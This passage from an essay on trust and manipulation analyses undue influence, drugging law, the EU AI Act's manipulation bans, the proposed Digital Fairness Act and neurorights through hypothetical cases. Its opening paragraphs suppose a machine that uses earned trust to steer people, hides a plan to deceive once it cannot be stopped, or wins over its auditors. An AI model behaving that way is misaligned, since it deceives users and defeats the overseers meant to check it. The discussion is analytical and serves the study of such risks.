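Another weakness is that the definition applies to one matter at a time. A machine could earn trust in thousands of trivial matters, such as tomorrow's weather or the spelling of "accommodate", and each would count as a success. It could also use earned trust in one matter to influence people in another. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily get him to drive past particular billboards or restaurants. The app would still deserve his trust to get him to his destination,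 so its score might not fall.

The definition also judges trust by how it arose, so it can't exclude someone who behaves perfectly until the stakes are high enough. A machine that gave honest advice for twenty years would earn trust by any reasonable standard, even if it had planned from the start to deceive everyone once nobody could stop it. Strictly speaking, hiding the plan would break the rule on honest evidence, because knowing about it would change people's minds. But nobody could detect the plan from the machine's record, which would match that of a machine without one. A target should therefore require trust to be deserved as well as earned, although nobody has a reliable way to check for a plan that has not yet affected anything.

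Somebody also has to apply the definition and report the score. If an auditor does this, the optimiser gains as much by winning over the auditor as by earning Ana's trust, and has only one person to persuade. The auditor's trust would have to meet the definition too, so someone else must check how the auditor came to trust the machine. Using several auditors who don't know one another would make this harder for the optimiser. So would secretly making the machine's advice worse from time to time, as in the experiment Jacovi and colleagues propose, to see whether the auditors' trust falls when it should.

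## Turning the distinction into law and enforceable rules

Courts cannot secretly make Ben's advice worse to see whether Ana's trust falls. They usually hear about a transaction long after it happened, from people who remember it differently, and sometimes one of the parties has died. Legal rules therefore have to settle who must prove what, and who loses if neither side can prove its case.

Few legal rules protect trust itself. Most protect property, bodies or consumers' choices, and they deal with manipulated trust only when it leads to a contract, a gift or an injury.

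### Undue influence

In the 1870s Miss Allcard belonged to the Sisters of the Poor, an English religious order whose members vowed poverty and obedience. Its rules forbade them to seek outside advice without permission. She gave railway stock and other property to the order's head, Miss Skinner, but later left and sued to recover what remained. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) the judges found that nobody had pressed her beyond what her vows and training involved. They still agreed that she had once been entitled to recover her property, though most of them thought she had lost that right by waiting about six years to sue.

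The modern rules come from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure her husband's business debts and later said he had unduly influenced her. According to 33 Bedford Row's *Undue Influence*, in 2024 the Court of Appeal still treated Lord Nicholls's speech in the case as the most authoritative.

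Lord Nicholls described two forms of undue influence. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of influence gained through a relationship, which may involve no pressure at all. The person who complains of undue influence normally has to prove it, but a court can infer it from two facts together:

- she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or he had gained power over her in some other way
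- the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it

If someone proves that she trusted another person and that the transaction between them is puzzling, the other person must produce evidence that he did not abuse his influence. Lord Nicholls observed that without the requirement of a puzzling transaction, courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume the influence, so the client or patient need not prove that she trusted the other person.

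If English law applies to Ana, she has to show that she trusted Ben with her money, because financial advisers are not among Lord Nicholls's examples of those relationships. In case C, the result depends mostly on what she did with the money.

| | Ana invests $50,000 with Ben on ordinary terms | Ana gives Ben $50,000 as a present |
|---|---|---|
| Did she place trust and confidence in him? | Yes | Yes |
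| Does the transaction call for an explanation? | No, since people hire advisers every day | Yes |
| Who must then produce evidence? | Ana | Ben |
| What evidence would help? | The message in which he lied about Friday | Proof that someone independent explained the gift to her first |

Independent advice is the usual way to rebut an inference of undue influence, but it doesn't always succeed. The House of Lords accepted that someone can understand a gift perfectly and still make it under another person's influence. Advice can also become a formality. Banks protect themselves by asking a solicitor to confirm that he has advised the wife, and the wives' lawyers argued that everyone knew this was a charade.

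Ben might lose the present even if he had acted honestly. In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (Court of Appeal, 2002), Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, gave £297,005 to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who had cooked for him and had once found him collapsed in his kitchen. The trial judge found that the gift was entirely his own idea and that she had never encouraged it. But nobody told Mr Pritler how much he was giving. The gift was almost 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing in the investments exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000, with only about £27,000 in cash left.

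After Mr Pritler died, his cousin sued and the Court of Appeal set the gift aside. Mrs Osborn had lied to the family's solicitors about his papers, but the court said the gift would have failed even if she had behaved blamelessly, because she could not prove that he had made it after "full, free and informed thought".

Courts accept such results because victims can seldom prove what happened in private. Suppose 100 people each make a large, puzzling gift to someone they trust, 70 of the gifts result from abuse, and no direct evidence survives. All 70 abusers keep the money if the givers must prove abuse, but 30 honest recipients lose their gifts if recipients must disprove it. An honest recipient can, however, arrange for the giver to get independent advice beforehand, which an abuser has good reason to avoid. If 25 of the 30 honest recipients and none of the abusers did this, courts would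 take money from only five honest people.

The doctrine has a gap that matters a great deal for case C, because courts need not ask how Ben won Ana's trust, whether with a good record or with lunches and praise. They generally start from the fact that she trusted him and ask whether he abused that trust. Lord Eldon wrote in 1807 that the question is "how the intention was produced", but he meant the intention to make the gift. Mrs Osborn seems to have earned Mr Pritler's trust, since she had looked after him for over a year, and the court still cancelled the gift. The inference never arises if Ben wins Ana's trust by flattery and then charges her a normal fee.

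### Drink and drugs in contract and criminal law

People who sign contracts while drunk are usually bound by them. In English law, a person can cancel a contract if she was too drunk to understand what she was doing and the other party knew it, unless she confirms it once sober. American courts apply a similar rule. In 1952, after some drinking, a Virginia restaurant owner called Zehmer wrote on the back of a customer's bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking and was "high as a Georgia pine". Virginia's highest court upheld the sale in 1954, partly because he had discussed the terms and rewritten the note so that his wife could sign it too, which suggested that he understood the deal.

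This rule would not help Ana in case D. She understands every clause of Ben's contract, and the drug affects only how she feels about him. She would do better to rely on undue influence, because secretly drugging someone is a clear example of unacceptable means. But if she invested on ordinary terms, she would have to prove that Ben drugged her, which would be hard because the drug might leave her blood long before it stopped affecting her opinion of him.

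The older English offences of drugging people fit Ben's drug badly. The Offences against the Person Act 1861 made it a crime to give someone a "noxious thing" with intent to "injure, aggrieve or annoy", and a more serious crime to use a stupefying or overpowering drug to commit another offence. In a 1968 case, a man called Weatherall had put a sleeping tablet in his wife's tea to search her handbag for evidence of an affair. The court found too little evidence that he meant to injure, aggrieve or annoy her.

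An honest Ben could make the same defence, since he means to make Ana richer. The dishonest Ben intends a theft, but he could argue that a drug that leaves her alert and able to read a contract neither stupefies nor overpowers her. A prosecutor might reply that it overpowers her caution, and could also charge the dishonest Ben with theft or fraud. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to replace some of this wording with a modern offence that explicitly mentions spiking.

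Criminal courts treat a drugged person's intentions differently from courts that hear disputes about gifts. In 1994, Britain's highest court held that a man who said a blackmailer had secretly drugged him was still guilty of a sexual offence if he had intended the act, even though he might never have done it sober. In a dispute about a gift, both sides often agree that the giver intended it, and the judge has to decide whether that intention came from an acceptable source. The two rules are compatible because they serve different purposes, but neither can safely be used in place of the other.

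### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Undue influence needs two people and a relationship. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers influence by machines, and its first two prohibitions concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies when four things are true:

- someone has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it
- the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
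- the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided
- the result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Children, for instance, may already have had little ability to make one.

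*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission reads these words, but it is not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). In the Commission's view, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn them because they improve its performance. The ban does not cover a provider whose system manipulates people only incidentally and who has taken appropriate precautions. This comes close to holding providers responsible for carelessness.

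The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about what he is doing and gives relevant, accurate information. He may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also make a difference. For example, under the guidelines, a language course that uses subliminal techniques to speed up learning is not manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them. Case E would be acceptable for the same reason if a machine were involved.

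The Commission's contrast is less convincing on the question of who benefits. It writes that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. But honest arguments can lead a client into a bad investment, and the gifted beginner's forgery benefits Ana as well as him.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much more from the ban. For example, the guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards giving up smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and their health improves. If an honest Ben used a chatbot with hidden images to make Ana trust him, and then invested her money well, he would probably escape the ban for the same reason. The dishonest Ben probably would not, because the guidelines count financial loss as harm.

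The romance fraudster Mark could use an AI system to find lonely people, who may be his easiest victims, and write to them. The European Commission does not regard loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, so Article 5(1)(b) would not cover the system, although Article 5(1)(a) might. Mark could not rely on the Act's exemption for personal use, because it does not extend to crime.

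National authorities enforce the bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. None appears to have announced a fine under either ban so far. An authority would have to show a plausible causal link between the technique and the decision, and between the decision and the harm. It can act before anyone is harmed, but Akbulut and colleagues' experiments suggest it may struggle to separate the effect of manipulation from that of information. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

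### European rules on manipulative design

Consumer law already covers some of what the AI Act leaves out, and it does not require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to mislead consumers or pressure them aggressively, and it lists practices that are always unfair. One is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time, to make people decide before they have time to think. Ben's lie about Friday seems to fit this, whatever the fund later earns, though his praise is not on the list.

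The more recent Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms. In a May policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) argued that the Act's scope and enforcement were too limited to prevent harmful design, and called for an ambitious new law covering digital services in general.

The Commission proposed such a law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that 52 practices would always be unfair, including ten examples of "dark patterns" (interfaces that deceive or manipulate people). Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is running out, messages that shame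 people for refusing an offer, and pre-ticked boxes. If Ben pre-ticked the box that gives him full control of Ana's savings, he would break the rule on pre-ticked boxes even if he never lied to her.

The proposal combines its list with broader rules, which could cover unlisted methods. Article 10 would prohibit any interface design that deceives or manipulates consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). A regulator relying on that article would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

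Some of the new rules would avoid that question by removing one step of proof. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that a trader who broke the rules in the chapter on virtual currencies, paid random rewards, addictive features and subscriptions would be acting unfairly even if no authority showed that the practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decision. This should make enforcement quicker, but it would also catch some designs that mislead nobody.

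The proposal may also protect people like Mark's victims better than Article 5(1)(b) does, if the person exploiting them is a trader. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that regulators would judge some practices from the viewpoint of vulnerable consumers if the trader could reasonably foresee their vulnerability, including vulnerability due to personal circumstances. A company that aimed its advertising at recently widowed people would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen their grief.

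Adults would also be able to switch off certain features that keep people using an app, including those that simulate a personal relationship. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that this option leaves the responsibility with users when the whole design is meant to undermine their choice. Her objection is especially strong for companion apps, because someone who has come to trust a simulated friend is unlikely to look for the switch that turns it off. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the text, so it may change.

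### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein goes further than consumer law and thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, by governments as well as companies. He is more cautious about making it a legal right. A statute that simply banned manipulation would be so vague that people could not tell in advance what it forbade. It would also be too broad, since it might apply to teasing, courtship and most election speeches.

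Sunstein would regulate manipulation the way the law regulates lying. Most lies are legal, even cruel ones, but legislators have banned perjury, fraud and false advertising because they do serious harm and courts can recognise them. He would begin with the worst manipulative practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent, which he compares to theft. Typical targets are subscriptions that take one click to start and a long telephone call to cancel, and charges that appear only after the buyer has entered her card details.

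An approximate definition is therefore enough for him. It only has to explain why certain practices belong together and help legislators choose which ones to ban. The statutes then describe each practice separately, so a court hearing a complaint about a hidden charge can decide whether the seller hid it without having to define manipulation.

The approach is sensible for a legislature, but it leaves much of case C unregulated. It would cover Ben's false deadline and any hidden commission. It would probably not cover the praise, which causes Ana no direct loss and which no statute could ban without also banning much ordinary politeness. Like any list of banned means, it would also lag behind new methods.

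### Laws that protect the mind

Some rules protect people's minds directly, whether or not they lose money or sign anything. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for "physical and mental integrity". Chile's constitution has long guaranteed physical and psychological integrity, and a 2021 amendment requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. These provisions come closest to the moral right against mental interference that Douglas defends.

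The best-known Chilean case was about reading a brain rather than changing one. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset that records electrical activity in the brain. He complained that Emotiv, an American company, kept his data on its servers. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and held that using such data for research required specific consent. The court did not have to decide when influence on a mind becomes interference, so its judgment is little help with Ben's flattery or even his drug.

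In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It urges governments to protect freedom of thought and mental privacy, to insist on informed consent, and to guard against devices that manipulate people or make them dependent. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children except as treatment. The recommendation is not legally binding, so Ana could not sue under it. It covers devices and related software, so it would apply to the magnet that produces trust while she sleeps but apparently not to a drug with the same effect, though it is hard to see why that difference should matter to her.

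### How the rules compare

The table leaves out UNESCO's recommendation because nobody has to prove anything under it. It also leaves out the right Sunstein proposes, because its details would depend on each statute.

| Rule | Means or outcome | Intent | Required harm | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | Means, though a puzzling transaction is evidence of them | Not required | None | On the person complaining, until she shows trust and a puzzling transaction |
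| Intoxication in contract | Her state of mind when she agreed | The other party must have known of her state | None | On the person who was drunk |
| Drugging offences of 1861 | Means, combined with a purpose | Required | Intended harm or annoyance, or another intended crime | On the prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Both | Not required | Significant, and at least reasonably likely | On the authority |
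| EU consumer law | Means for listed practices, likely effect on decisions for most others | Usually not required | None beyond a distorted decision | Mostly on the authority or claimant, but a court can make traders back up factual claims |
| Chile's constitution | Effect on mental integrity or brain data | Not required | A threat to the right is enough | On the person complaining |

The rules that require the least proof of wrongdoing also have the mildest consequences. The court made Mrs Osborn return the money without needing to find that she had manipulated anyone. A prosecutor who wants to send Ben to prison has to prove much more, and fines under the AI Act depend on a demanding test of harm. This is reasonable, because a mistaken order to return a gift does less damage than a mistaken conviction. It also means that if a court refused to convict Ben, Ana would learn little about whether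 he won her trust honestly.

Forgery is the easiest of Ben's methods for the law to deal with. In English law, Ana can normally cancel a contract she made because of a false statement, even if she lost nothing, and Ben can be guilty of fraud if he dishonestly forged the record to win her fees. The sincere-looking lunches and the praise are the hardest, because they break no rule in the table unless they lead to an odd-looking transaction or exploit a weakness covered by statute. An honest Ben who uses them to win an ordinary client faces little legal risk, although by the test of carelessness about reasons he has still manipulated her.
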